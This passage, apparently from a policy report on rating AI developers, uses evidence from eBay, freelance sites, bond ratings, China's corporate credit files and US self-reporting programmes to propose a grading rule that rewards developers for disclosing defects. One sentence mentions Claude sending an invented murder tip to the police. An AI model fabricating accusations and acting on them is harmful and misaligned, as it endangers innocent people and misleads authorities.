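Private ratings covered only a short period, so the team also used the comments that employers had written since the website's early days. They trained a program on 1,492 early comments to predict the star rating from the words, then applied it to later comments. The actual average rose by 0.90 stars between 2006 and 2016, from 3.96 to 4.86, but the program predicted an average of only 4.25 from the 2016 comments. By this estimate, the other 0.61 stars, or 68% of the rise, were inflation. Training the program on a larger and later set of comments lowered the estimate to 57%.

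A simpler method was to compare 7,300 pairs of identical sentences from 2008 and 2015. The same words came with 0.11 more stars in 2015, about half the total rise between those years. According to the 2020 revision, employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

These shares are uncertain, since a 2017 version of the paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run*, attributed only 35–45% of the rise to inflation. All the estimates would be too low if written praise has also become inflated. They would be too high if employers now write blander comments, because the program would then underestimate how satisfied they were. It is fairly safe to conclude that standards fell a good deal, but no single percentage is reliable.

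In March 2015 the website began to show each freelancer's average private score to future employers. It updated the average only after five new ratings, so freelancers could not tell who had given which score. Private scores started rising at once, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. Filippas and colleagues calculated that at the later rate of increase the average would reach the top of the scale in about seven years. Employers had little reason to fear reprisals from freelancers who could not identify them, so they probably gave higher scores because they did not want to hurt freelancers' prospects. Anonymity therefore does more to remove the fear of reprisals than to stop raters from inflating scores out of kindness.

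### What silent buyers leave out

A rating can also be too high because unhappy people don't leave feedback. Only about 65% of eBay buyers left feedback in the period that Nosko and Tadelis studied. In October 2011, buyers left negative feedback on 0.39% of more than 44 million American transactions but opened formal disputes on over 1%, even though a dispute takes much more effort.

eBay divided a seller's positive ratings by all the ratings that buyers had left, which gave an average of 99.3% across sellers. Nosko and Tadelis divided them by all the seller's transactions instead, and the average fell to 64%. Suppose two sellers each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, so that eBay gives both 99%. If one made 120 sales and the other 150, their corrected scores are 82.5% and 66%.

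Many satisfied buyers never leave feedback, so the other 36% of transactions did not all go badly. The corrected score still helps compare sellers because unhappy buyers are more likely to stay silent. Nosko and Tadelis found that buyers had fewer bad experiences with sellers who had higher corrected scores.

They also ran an experiment from 14 December 2011 to 2 January 2012, in which eBay moved sellers with high corrected scores up the search results for 10% of its American traffic. About 61.9% of the users who saw the new ranking bought something on eBay again within 180 days, compared with 61.6% of the others. After adjusting for users' earlier behaviour, the difference was only 0.1 percentage points. But the new ranking hardly changed whom people bought from, as the average corrected score of the chosen sellers rose by 0.7 points. Users who saw the new ranking were no less likely to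 find something to buy.

Nosko and Tadelis advised eBay to keep the corrected score hidden from buyers because they expected sellers to harass silent buyers for positive ratings if the score became public. The designer of a public rating of AI developers cannot hide its method and so has to assume that developers will try to improve whatever the rating counts.

### When the seller can hit back

Until 2008, eBay sellers could also leave negative feedback for buyers, and many used it as a threat. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) found that when both sides complained, the seller complained second in more than 85% of transactions. Sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own typically did so within a day.

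In 2007 eBay added a set of detailed ratings that sellers could see only as averages. Sellers retaliated 47% of the time when a buyer left an openly negative rating, but only 0.4% of the time when a buyer gave the lowest detailed rating and an openly positive one. About 15% of buyers who gave the lowest detailed rating hid it by also leaving an openly positive one. Retaliation made up less than 1.2% of the cases in which both sides left feedback, so the threat of retaliation can distort ratings even if sellers rarely carry it out.

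Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels also tested remedies in a laboratory market, where sellers chose the quality of what they delivered. Under eBay's old rules, a seller with a feedback score of 10 had about a 50% chance of delivering high quality. The chance rose to 80% when each side's rating stayed hidden until both had rated or time had run out, and to the same level when buyers could add a detailed rating that sellers could not answer.

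eBay went further in May 2008 and stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback at all. Complaining was now safer, so one might expect more complaints. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, found the opposite in eBay's electronics category. Negative ratings fell by 50%, low detailed ratings by 19% and disputes by 17%. The fall in disputes suggests that buyers really were getting better service, because a dispute is a request for help and not just an opinion. This is only a before-and-after comparison, however, and eBay also shortened the time for leaving feedback in the same period.

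Economists disagree about why service improved. Hui and colleagues attribute 49–77% of the improvement to weak sellers leaving or selling less, and the rest to greater effort by sellers. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, studied the same change and also found more satisfied buyers, but no increase in the number of sellers leaving. Hui and colleagues reply that the sample was mostly established sellers, who seldom leave, and that the study misses sellers who stayed but sold less. Both teams accept that conduct improved after honest critics were protected, which is more useful for a rater to know than why it improved.

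### Changing the words on the scale

Garg and Johari tried a much simpler remedy on the labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied. For 90 days in 2018, the website asked roughly 59,000 clients an extra question about each freelancer, and chose at random which version each client saw. One version asked for an overall score from 0 to 5. Another asked the same question but offered six descriptions instead of numbers, from "Terrible" through "Good" and "Great" to "Best possible freelancer!" Other versions asked clients to compare the freelancer with their expectations or with people they had hired before.

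On the numerical scale, 80.6% of ratings were a perfect 5, compared with at most 35.8% in the top category on the scales with words. Garg and Johari suggest that people feel fairly honest giving five stars for ordinary work, because everyone does it, but would feel they were lying by calling an ordinary freelancer the best they had ever hired.

A wider spread of marks is not necessarily more accurate. Clients seem to have read the six descriptions carelessly. When the website shuffled their order, clients picked whichever came first 25% of the time, instead of the 17% expected by chance. Average ratings did not visibly rise during the 90 days, but inflation on the original scale took years. The most active clients seemed to become more generous with practice, by perhaps one point after 100 ratings.

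In one version, the website told clients that their answer would not affect the freelancer's score. The average answer was 3.78 with this assurance and 3.76 without it. This seems to contradict the idea that raters soften their marks out of kindness, though clients may not have expected their answer to do much harm in either case, because the question was optional and appeared among the private ratings.

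A rater of AI developers could apply this by wording each grade so that reviewers would be embarrassed to award it wrongly. For example, the rater could replace "Good transparency", which is easy to award to almost anyone, with "Published every required test result, including the failures". The second description is either true or false, so a reviewer who awards it wrongly can expect someone to notice.

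### Which AI raters have reason to be lenient

Grades in the AI Safety Index do not appear to have inflated in this way so far. The top overall grade has stayed between C and C+ since the first edition in 2024. The reviewers have little to lose by being harsh, since they work mostly from published evidence and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. They resemble film reviewers more than employers rating freelancers, and Filippas and colleagues note that reviews of products such as films show no similar inflation.

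A steady top grade does not prove that standards have stayed the same, because the companies and the evidence have changed. The institute could test whether standards have slipped by adapting the comparison of identical sentences. It could remove the names and dates from a company's 2024 file, mix it in with the current files, and have several reviewers grade it. If they gave it a clearly higher grade than it received in 2024, standards would probably have slipped. Reviewers might recognise the company from its models, so a composite file drawn from several companies would work better.

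Evaluators who need a developer's cooperation are much closer to the eBay buyer's position. They need permission to test an unreleased model or read internal records, and they will want it again for the next model. Brundage and colleagues found that the developer also influences what evaluators publish and when. An evaluator may therefore soften a report even if the developer pays it nothing. Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens, because they never see the harsher draft.

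eBay's remedies would need some changes to work here. Averaging the ratings of several evaluators would not hide who was critical, because few organisations get this kind of access and the developer knows what each of them tested. It would help more to settle the terms before the evaluator has found anything. The developer could promise access to its next two models whatever the first report concludes. It could have a fixed time to correct errors and request security redactions, but no right to approve the conclusions. The evaluator could send the report to an independent body at the same moment as to the developer, much as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would require of IVOs.

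Raters can encourage such terms by asking every evaluator to publish them. Readers need to know how long the evaluator had the model, what it was not allowed to test, and who could delay or block its report. They should also know about evaluations that began but never led to a published report, which are the equivalent of eBay buyers who leave no feedback. If a developer gives an evaluator less access after a critical report, the rater should ask both why.

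### Counting the tests that were due

A developer that publishes only its good results inflates its rating, just as unhappy buyers who say nothing inflate a seller's. A rater can adapt the correction that Nosko and Tadelis used on eBay by dividing the number of favourable results by the number of tests required instead of the number published. Suppose a rater requires 20 tests of each new model. Birch publishes eight results, all favourable, and Alder publishes 18, of which 15 are favourable. Dividing by published results gives Birch 100% and Alder 83%, while dividing by required tests gives Birch 40% and Alder 75%.

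| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Tests due | 20 | 20 |
| Results published | 18 | 8 |
| Favourable results | 15 | 8 |
| Favourable, as a share of results published | 83% | 100% |
| Favourable, as a share of tests due | 75% | 40% |
| Published, as a share of tests due | 90% | 40% |

Birch leads if the rater looks only at what the two companies published, and Alder leads on both of the other measures. The rater shouldn't assume that Birch failed the 12 missing tests, since Birch may not have run them. The rater could instead report a range for each company's favourable share. Birch's would run from 40%, if all the missing results were bad, to 100%, if they were all good. Alder's would run from 75% to 85%. A hospital could see from these ranges that it knows much more about Alder's model.

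The correction also removes the reward for hiding a bad result. If Alder withheld its three unfavourable results, the favourable share of its published results would rise from 83% to 100%, but the favourable share of all its tests due would stay at 75%. The share of due tests with published results would fall from 90% to 75%. That share belongs in the disclosure grade, where a bad result should count as much as a good one, while the favourable share belongs in the safety grade.

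All of this depends on fixing the list of tests before anyone knows the results. The rater could publish the list each January for models released from July onwards. For each test, it would need to specify the method, the minimum effort, the result that counts as favourable and the deadline for publication. A developer whose model cannot process images could ask for an exemption from an image test, but it would have to ask before running the test, so that developers could not dismiss a test as irrelevant after failing it. The rater would publish the request and its decision.

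If a test result was too dangerous to publish in full, the developer could give the details to a trusted technical body and publish only the general result. The rater would count the test as published once that body confirmed that the general result matched the details.

Developers will try to improve this number, just as sellers would have pestered silent buyers. The easiest way would be to run all 20 tests badly. Random rechecks like Gujarat's would help, and the rater could treat any result that did not hold up as missing. Developers may also lobby to remove the hardest tests. The rater should therefore keep most of the list the same each year, explain every removal, and show how each company would have scored on last year's list, so that readers don't mistake an easier list for progress.

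A fixed list would probably not have covered the invented murder tip that Claude sent to the police. Developers should report such unexpected faults separately. The rater should not add them to the 20 tests, because a company could then dilute its failures with any number of extra tests it expected to pass.

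## What consequences to attach to a grade: evidence from enterprise credit scores

Even an accurate grade may change nothing if no customer, lender or regulator acts on it. If one does, the consequences can range from a slightly higher interest rate to the loss of loans and public contracts. The first bond ratings had no legal force, whereas Chinese authorities use grades and lists of companies to decide which ones to inspect, reward and punish.

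### A grade that no law required anyone to use

On 23 April 1909 John Moody published letter grades, from Aaa down to E, for nearly 1,300 American railroad bonds. The railroads paid him nothing, and no regulation referred to the grades. He had little inside knowledge. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) shows that a few published figures and the bonds' market prices explain over 80% of the differences in grades between railroads. If investors had already absorbed that information, the grades should not have moved prices.

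Bernstein and colleagues tested this with two years of weekly prices for 454 rated bonds from 44 railroads. They sorted the railroads into four groups by yield, the annual return investors demanded, which is higher for riskier bonds. A railroad had a bad surprise if Moody graded it below the typical railroad in its group. They then compared the yields of railroads that had a bad surprise with those of railroads that had the same grade but no bad surprise.

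The gap between the two sets of yields was flat in the year before publication, began to widen immediately afterwards, and levelled off about six months later. A bad surprise raised yields by 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points relative to the other bonds. At 0.2 points, a railroad borrowing $10 million would pay an extra $20,000 a year.

The grades probably worked by making complicated accounts easier to use. Some obscure bonds got a grade only because the same railroad had better-known ones. After publication, the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices for these bonds narrowed sharply compared with similar ungraded bonds. The comparison uses fewer than 30 ungraded bonds, so the exact size of the narrowing is doubtful. But investment bankers, who profited from knowing more than their customers, strongly opposed the ratings, which suggests that ordinary investors were learning something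 from them.

A bad surprise also hurt railroads with strong reputations less. It raised yields by 0.30 points for railroads with no leading financiers on their boards, but hardly at all for those with three or more. An AI developer with famous backers and loyal customers might likewise lose little from a poor grade.

A rating can therefore affect a company's costs without legal backing, at least when professional investors read it. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure whether the railroads became safer or more open. The railroads' accounts were already public, unlike an AI developer's test results, so Moody's grades gave the railroads no new reason to hide a fault from him.

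Regulators began to rely on bond ratings in 1931, and new rules in 1975 increased that reliance. *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?* (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard, 2014) found that companies with the same grade were more likely to default if they were rated after the 1975 change. In the later version, *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?*, companies first rated Baa, one step above speculative grade, were 19% more likely to drop to speculative grade under the new rules. The rules also protected the established agencies from new competitors, and Standard & Poor's had started charging issuers in 1974. Regulators' reliance on the grades may therefore explain only part of the decline in rating quality.

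### Files, lists and many scores

China's corporate social credit system attaches much heavier consequences to a company's record. *China's Corporate Social Credit System* (Lin and Milhaupt, 2021) describes the system, which the government has been building since 2014, as a collection of files, lists and local scores rather than a single national score.

Each registered company's file includes fines, court judgments, unpaid taxes and inspection results. Government agencies also keep blacklists of serious offenders and redlists of companies with good records. A blacklisted company may face more inspections, fail to get official approvals, or lose the right to borrow or issue shares. Its legal representative goes on the blacklist too. A redlisted company may get easier loans and fewer inspections.

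Local governments were supposed to turn the files into scores, but most were slow. By June 2022 only 12 provinces and municipalities had published a scoring standard, and only Zhejiang and Shandong had finished their computer systems. Companies with high scores were to get less supervision and a better chance of winning public contracts.

The national government is now trying to make the grades more uniform. The State Council, China's cabinet, approved the *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026), dated 29 March. Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) reported the plan on 2 April. Under the plan, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, grades each company's overall compliance. Industry regulators add their own grades, and private agencies assess the risk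 that a company will default. Official grades should normally run from A to D, with a new evaluation at least once a year.

So a company will still have several grades. The customs authority, for example, introduced its own five-tier scale on 1 April 2026, according to China Briefing's *China Customs Compliance Alert*. CMS, a law firm, reports that a general law on social credit has not advanced since the government published a draft in November 2022.

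Under the plan, industry regulators must adjust their supervision to a company's grade, and should consider the grade when they give out awards, subsidies and fast-track services. But officials may not use grades as a pretext for illegal barriers to entry, or to reduce public services that a company is entitled to. The plan orders a clean-up, by the end of 2026, of local schemes that ignore the national rules for their industry. Presumably some local governments had attached consequences to grades that the central government did not want.

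### Bonus points in Zhejiang

Zhejiang, a wealthy coastal province, was the first to publish its scores. On 1 July 2021, Lin and Milhaupt collected the scores of all 531 Zhejiang companies listed on mainland exchanges. The score has five components, which add up to 1,000 points.

| Component | Maximum | Average | What changes the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic data | 80 | 79 | Loses points for dishonest managers or abnormal operations |
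| Finance and taxation | 195 | 190 | Loses points for unpaid debts, taxes or social insurance |
| Governance | 90 | 89 | Loses points for accidents and poor inspection results |
| Compliance | 450 | 436 | Loses points for penalties and crimes |
| Social responsibility | 185 | 71 | Gains points for official awards, redlisting, donations and volunteering |

About 74% of the companies scored 850 or more, which the province calls "excellent". Listed companies in a rich province may be unusually law-abiding, or the files may be missing many violations. Either way, scores on the four components that record misconduct differ little between companies.

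The fifth component, bonus points, is worth only 185 points but can decide whether a company gets the top rating. A company with a clean record and no bonus points scores 815, which is "good", and needs 35 bonus points to become "excellent". The average company has 71, so it can lose 36 points for violations and still be "excellent".

Lin and Milhaupt then examined which companies scored highest, using the 414 for which they had full data. They counted a company as politically connected if its chief executive or any director had held a fairly senior post in the government or the Communist Party. Just over half were connected, and these scored 10.5 points higher than unconnected companies of similar size, age, industry, city and finances. Neither state ownership nor profitability made a clear difference to the total score.

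The study attributes the advantage to the social responsibility component, the only one in which connected companies did significantly better. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because connected companies gained a similar amount for compliance (4.7 points) as for social responsibility (4.5 points). The compliance gain was not statistically significant, and the social responsibility gain only just passed a lenient test. Officials may also have penalised connected companies less often, or those companies may have broken fewer rules.

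The companies also earned only about 1% of the points available for donations and volunteering, which were the easiest to earn, so most of their bonus came from awards and redlisting. Lin and Milhaupt expect the points for charity to encourage companies to support causes that the Party approves of. Their prediction is reasonable, but they cannot test it with one set of scores from one province. They would need to see whether donations rose after companies learned how the score worked, and whether the same happened elsewhere.

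### Clearing a record after an afternoon's course

Records of violations can do a company so much harm that it will pay to get rid of them. Credit repair is the procedure for having a recorded violation removed or shortened in a government credit file. A trade in credit repair grew quickly after July 2019, when Credit China, the official website for these records, began to offer the service.

Sixth Tone's *How Chinese Companies Are Getting Off Social Credit Blacklists* describes a Wenzhou shop owner whom the authorities had fined 10,000 yuan for selling veterinary drugs without a licence. He paid 1,800 yuan for a short course, took a test on his phone, and found a few days later that the record was gone. Most providers charged between 1,700 and 8,000 yuan for three- to four-hour courses on subjects such as industrial policy and regulation. One provider required 12 correct answers out of 20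 multiple-choice questions, and participants could look up the answers online.

The rules divided violations into three classes. For a common violation, a company had to show that it had complied with the penalty and promise not to offend again. For a serious violation, it also had to undergo training. An exceptionally severe violation had to stay on display for three years. Companies complained that they could not tell which class their violations were in.

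In a more troubling case, the authorities fined a hazardous-waste company in Shandong province 690,000 yuan for its role in a poisoning that killed five people in December 2017. The company also lost public contracts that it had recently won, but by September 2019 it had restored its credit status. Reporters from Caixin, the Chinese news outlet that investigated the trade, found no record of the poisoning on the relevant official credit websites, though some commercial websites still showed it.

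Chinese procurement law excludes companies with significant violations in the previous three years, and purchasing officers often check Credit China. A company with a cleared record could therefore bid before the three years are up, although Sixth Tone found no evidence that this one had done so. Dai Xin, a law professor at Peking University, argued that companies would lose their reason to obey the law if they expected to restore their records by studying for a day and paying a few thousand yuan.

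Officials had a reasonable case for some form of repair. An old violation could cut a company off from services and business long after it had corrected the problem, and the chance to clear its record gave it a reason to correct the problem in the first place. Officials also said that courses were optional and that most companies used free government services. According to China Justice Observer (2023), the planning commission said when it issued trial rules in January 2023 that the system was not meant to abandon dishonest companies permanently.

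That argument supports letting companies repair their credit, but not by taking these courses. A waste company becomes safer by changing how it handles waste, and a purchasing officer can't learn whether the company has done that from a quiz on industrial policy.

### What the later rules changed

The planning commission replaced the trial rules with *信用修复管理办法*, or Measures for the Administration of Credit Repair, which took effect on 1 April 2026. The new measures fix the most obvious faults of the old trade but make it harder for outsiders to find a cleared violation.

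| | 2019 rules and practice | Measures in force since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Required for serious violations | Not among the listed conditions |
| Cost | Often 1,700 to 8,000 yuan, though free courses existed | The body that runs Credit China may not charge |
| Main conditions | Comply with the penalty and promise not to offend again | Correct the violation, meet all obligations and make a public pledge |
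| Worst violations | On display for three years | On display for one to three years |
| Commercial websites | Some kept records that Credit China had removed | Those that take data from Credit China must match it |

A company that submits false documents gets a new entry that stays up for three years, and it cannot clear the original violation during that time. This penalty is sensible because it leaves a company that lies about the repair worse off than one that waits.

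It is less clear that the waste company would be treated more strictly today. If officials classed its violation as serious, it could apply to have the record removed after one year, as long as it had corrected the problem and no special rule or unfinished penalty prevented this. The record could therefore disappear about as quickly as before. The commercial websites where Caixin still found a record of the poisoning might also have to delete it if they got their data from Credit China.

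The market regulator sets somewhat better conditions for the violations it handles. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's *市场监督管理信用修复管理办法* (2025), a company that wants to clear a penalty early must have removed the harmful effects of its violation and not have received another penalty for the same kind of offence. If it lost its business licence, the record stays up for the full three years. Officials may check the company's claims on site. The record of the repair remains available under the rules for company archives, but an ordinary customer is unlikely to look there.

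Both sets of rules reward a company for correcting a violation, but neither offers anything extra to a company that reported the violation itself. None of the twelve articles of the 2026 *Implementation Plan* offers an extra reward for self-reporting either. After a repair, officials recalculate the company's grade from the updated file.

A company that comes forward may benefit indirectly, because it might get a lenient fine and therefore a shorter record. The market regulator removes the record of a fine of up to 50,000 yuan after three months if officials set the fine at the lenient end of the scale, whereas the record of an ordinary violation can stay up for a year. But the official decides how lenient the fine is, so the company cannot be sure of a shorter record when it decides whether to come forward.

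### When loans depend on looking clean

Companies can also respond to heavy consequences by changing what they say about themselves. In 2012 China's banking regulator told banks to sort their borrowers by environmental risk and refuse credit to those that did not reduce it. Banks judged the risk largely from companies' own reports, because checking the facts cost money.

*Corporate Greenwashing Unexpectedly Caused by the Green Credit Policy* (2024) examines listed Chinese companies from 2008 to 2023. It counts how many of seven kinds of favourable environmental information each company disclosed, such as awards, training or compliance with emission limits. It then compares this with the company's audited spending on environmental protection:

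greenwashing = favourable items disclosed ÷ log(environmental investment + 1)

After 2012 this measure rose most among companies in restricted industries that relied heavily on outside finance, meaning that their favourable disclosures grew faster than their environmental investment. The effect was weaker for state-owned companies and for those that could get credit from suppliers and customers. These companies had less need for bank loans, which suggests that this need drove the increase.

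However, the logarithm makes large increases in spending look small. Suppose a company doubles its investment from 100 to 200 units and reports four favourable items instead of three. The bottom of the fraction rises by 15% and the top by 33%, so the company appears to be greenwashing more. The measure also ignores unfavourable disclosures, and the extra favourable ones may well be true. The study is good evidence that companies gave banks more good news when loans depended on it, but weaker evidence that they misled anyone.

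A rater of AI developers should expect a similar result. If a government department will buy only from developers with a good disclosure grade, and the grade depends on policies and reports, developers will produce more of both, but their testing may not improve.

### How much should hang on a developer's grade

Heavier consequences make a good grade more valuable, but whether they encourage honesty depends on what the grade rewards. The invented developer from the disclosure condition loses $5 million through its rating if it reports a defect and $40 million if someone catches it hiding one, on top of its other losses. Suppose insurers and purchasing offices begin to act on the grade, increasing both rating losses. The table shows the chance of detection above which reporting a defect costs the developer less than hiding it, first for this rater and then for one whose deduction for a reported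 defect costs $20 million.

| Weight of the consequences | Reporting costs 5 through the rating | Reporting costs 20 through the rating |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 25% | 40% |
| Three times as heavy | 19% | 44% |
| Ten times as heavy | 15% | 48% |

Under the first rater, heavier consequences make more developers report defects, because concealment harms a developer eight times as much as disclosure does. Heavier consequences make fewer developers report under the second rater, so a government that made public contracts depend on that rater's grade would make concealment more common while appearing to take safety seriously.

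Even under the first rater, heavier consequences make it more profitable to hide a defect that is unlikely to come out. At a 2% chance of detection, concealment saves the developer $23 million under current consequences and about $61 million if they are ten times as heavy. So the heaviest consequences should depend on facts that outsiders can check, such as whether a developer let an assessor see its test records. A grade that relies on the developer's own list of faults should have lighter consequences until detection improves.

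How suddenly the consequences begin also matters. If a hospital group buys only from developers with at least a B, a developer just above that cutoff could lose a large contract by admitting one more fault. It would be better for the group to tighten its requirements gradually as the grade falls, with more testing or supervision for a C than for a B.

Inspections are a useful consequence because they also make detection more likely. But China's practice of inspecting highly graded companies less could backfire with AI, because a developer that hides its faults well would get a good grade and then fewer inspections, making the next fault easier to hide. If a good grade cut the chance of detection from 30% to 20%, the developer in the example would switch from reporting faults to concealing them. All developers should therefore face random checks whatever their grade, and those with poor grades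 should face extra inspections.

Bonus points need limits too. An AI rater might want to reward developers for funding safety research or signing a public commitment, as the AI Safety Index already does in a small way for signatures. These may be worthwhile, but they are easier than admitting that a model helps with a pathogen. The rater could list them beside the grade without giving points, or cap the points so they can never make up for a hidden fault. Under the Chinese plan, a company with a D for overall compliance can't get an A from its industry regulator, however well it does on that regulator's other indicators. An AI rater could similarly bar any developer with a recent proven concealment from the top disclosure grade.

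Governments should be especially careful with bonus points because they can use them to reward political support. A developer that depends on public contracts might find it easier to praise the government's AI policy than to improve its testing, and readers would have trouble telling from a single score which it had done.

### Recovery without erasure

A developer with the lowest possible grade has little left to lose through its rating. In the invented example, its other losses would be $20 million for reporting and $60 million for getting caught, so it would report only if it thought the chance of detection was above 33%, instead of 25%. The Chinese officials were therefore right that a company needs some way to recover.

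But a rater can restore a grade without deleting the reason it was lowered. Suppose Alder hid the fault that led its model to give partial help with a pathogen, and an assessor found it. The public record could show when Alder learned of the fault, when the assessor exposed it, when it was repaired, and how the repair did in an outside test. The concealment might count fully against Alder's disclosure grade for a year and half as much for another year, provided that Alder hid nothing else. The entry would stay on the record, so a customer could see that Alder had recovered and a researcher could see whether it later hid another fault.

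Alder should have to earn this recovery. The market regulator's conditions, that the company has removed the harm and not repeated the offence, are a better model than a course or a pledge. If the fault was technical, someone Alder did not choose should try to reproduce it. If Alder concealed a defect, an assessor could compare its next model card with its internal test records. The record should also cover the company as well as the model, because a developer may replace a model within months and could otherwise leave its history behind.

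The Chinese experience is much less useful for working out how to get Alder to report the fault in the first place. Most of the entries in these files begin with a violation that an official has already found and penalised, and Zhejiang's scores left out information that companies volunteered about themselves. The authority that imposed a fine already knows about it, so credit repair has never depended on companies revealing something unknown. To get an AI developer to reveal an unknown defect, a rater would have to promise leniency for self-reports in advance, in terms definite enough for the developer to rely on.

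## Writing and testing a scoring rule for self-reported defects

American regulators have promised leniency in writing for decades. Their programmes for polluters, pilots and price-fixers have attracted very different reports, largely because they offer different incentives.

### A discount for polluters that confess

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has cut fines for companies that report their own violations, under its Audit Policy. A fine normally has two parts. One reflects the gravity of the violation, and the other recovers the money the company saved by breaking the law. EPA waives the whole gravity part if the company found the violation through a systematic audit, reported it within 21 days, fixed it (usually within 60 days) and took steps to prevent another. A company that meets the other conditions but found the violation without such an audit gets 75% off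 the gravity part. EPA can still collect the savings.

A company gets no discount if a regulator would probably have found the violation anyway, or if the same facility had a similar one in the past three years. The policy also excludes violations that caused serious harm or may have put people in imminent danger. Of nearly 28,000 facilities that disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, EPA turned down fewer than a dozen under this exclusion, according to a statement quoted by EHS Daily Advisor. Companies with violations that serious may not have disclosed them.

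Companies still use the policy. EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026) counts 538 disclosures and agreements with new owners in fiscal 2025, covering 957 facilities. But the count doesn't measure how serious the violations were. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) compared self-reports from the policy's early years with the violations EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to file reports, notify officials or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reports but 17% of the ordinary cases. The average fine, before any discount, was $5,674 for a self-reported violation and $17,800 for one that EPA pursued through its own administrative courts.

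The terms of the discount may explain this. A company that reports still pays back its savings, while one that keeps quiet pays the whole fine if EPA catches it. In Pfaff and colleagues' calculation, reporting is therefore cheaper when

gravity part as a share of the fine > 1 − detection probability

The telephone company GTE had failed to notify officials about batteries containing sulphuric acid. EPA waived the gravity part of the fine, $2.38 million, and collected only the remaining $52,264. Because the gravity part was 98% of the fine, reporting was worthwhile at any detection probability above 2%. This threshold depends on the gravity part's share of the fine, not on the fine's size. If a factory has saved a lot of money by not replacing its filters, the gravity part might be only 40% of its fine, and it should report only if it thinks the chance of detection is above 60%.

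A rater of AI developers has the same problem, because it can waive its own deduction for a fault but can't prevent the lost sales or lawsuits that may follow from admitting it. Its leniency will therefore work best on faults where those losses would be small.

Minor confessions could still be useful if the companies that make them later behave better. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, matched 688 facilities that had reported their own violations with others in the same industry that had the same recent record of inspections, violations and penalties. After reporting, the self-reporting facilities had 20% fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals than the matched group, or about 0.35 fewer a year. The improvement came from facilities with clean records over the previous two years, with no clear change among those with recent violations.

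Matching cannot rule out that a facility self-reported because new managers had already decided to clean it up. Self-reports would then not cause the improvement, but they would still help a regulator identify improving companies and decide which to trust. Regulators seemed to trust these facilities, since inspections fell by 17% after a self-report, and by 23% at facilities with clean records. The published version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011), concluded that the lighter enforcement was justified.

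Researchers disagree about whether inspections encourage self-reporting. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, cite their own finding that facilities were more likely to report their own violations after a recent inspection or prosecution. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compares 551 companies that used the policy with 551 that did not, and finds no such effect. However, every company in the second group had been caught breaking the law, so many of them had presumably been inspected too, which would make an effect hard to detect.

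### Pilots and price-fixers

The Aviation Safety Reporting System offers confidentiality as well as leniency. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. An analyst removes anything that could identify the reporter. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has that power, is not allowed to use the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes.

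A pilot who breaks a rule can also escape a fine or a suspended licence by showing that they sent NASA a report within 10 days. According to NASA (2021), the violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. AIN's *NASA Clarifies Its Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2007) explains that a person can file any number of reports, but that there is a limit on how often they can use the immunity. Filing more reports therefore doesn't earn a pilot more leniency.

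The system now receives over 10,000 reports a month, according to NASA's *CALLBACK*. Most are probably minor. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* lists more than 100,000 reports and 243 alert notices for 2023, or roughly one alert for every 400 reports. That rate is reasonable if NASA has enough analysts to find the serious reports. NASA also says that nobody has ever breached a reporter's confidentiality. But it is hard to say how much safer the system has made flying. Toffel and Short quote a 2004 finding by congressional auditors that the system had no formal national evaluation, almost thirty years after it began.

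The US Justice Department's leniency policy for cartels, groups of companies that secretly fix prices, offers a larger reward, but only to the first company to report. Since 1993, that company has been guaranteed immunity from criminal prosecution if the department was not already investigating the cartel and the company cooperates and was not the ringleader. By the department's own account, applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. These reports are serious because price-fixing is a crime, but nobody can count the cartels that stayed hidden.

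This works because every member of a cartel knows that another member could confess first. A developer with a secret fault usually has no accomplice who could do that. But a jailbreak that works on several companies' models creates a similar situation, because each company may suspect that the others have found it too. A rater could give extra credit to the first developer to report a fault that its rivals share.

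### The rule in six steps

A rater of AI developers can adopt EPA's deadline and, like NASA, disregard the number of reports. It can also drop EPA's exclusion of serious harm, because outsiders most need to hear about the most dangerous faults. The rule below does all three, using invented weights.

1. **Fix the tests due.** The rater publishes a list of 20 tests before developers know the results.
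2. **Mark coverage.** A developer gets 3.5 points for each required test whose result it publishes, good or bad, up to 70.
3. **Credit prompt reports.** It gets 5 points for each separate fault it reports within 21 days of learning of it, or at the model's release if that is later. The credit is the same however bad the fault is, and stops at 30 points. A developer with fewer than six faults can earn the rest of the 30 by letting an assessor search its records and find nothing withheld.
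4. **Deduct for concealment.** It loses 20 points for each fault that it knew about and had not reported by the deadline when someone else raised it. A late report earns nothing but avoids the deduction if nobody outside has raised the fault yet, so a developer that missed the deadline still has a reason to come forward.
5. **Mark repair.** The safety grade starts from the share of required tests with favourable results. The rater takes off 4 points for each known fault that those tests did not reveal, until someone the developer did not choose confirms the repair.
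6. **Publish both grades side by side.** Neither appears without the other.

The disclosure grade, which cannot fall below zero, is therefore

70 × share of tests due with published results + 5 × faults reported on time (at most 30) − 20 × faults withheld

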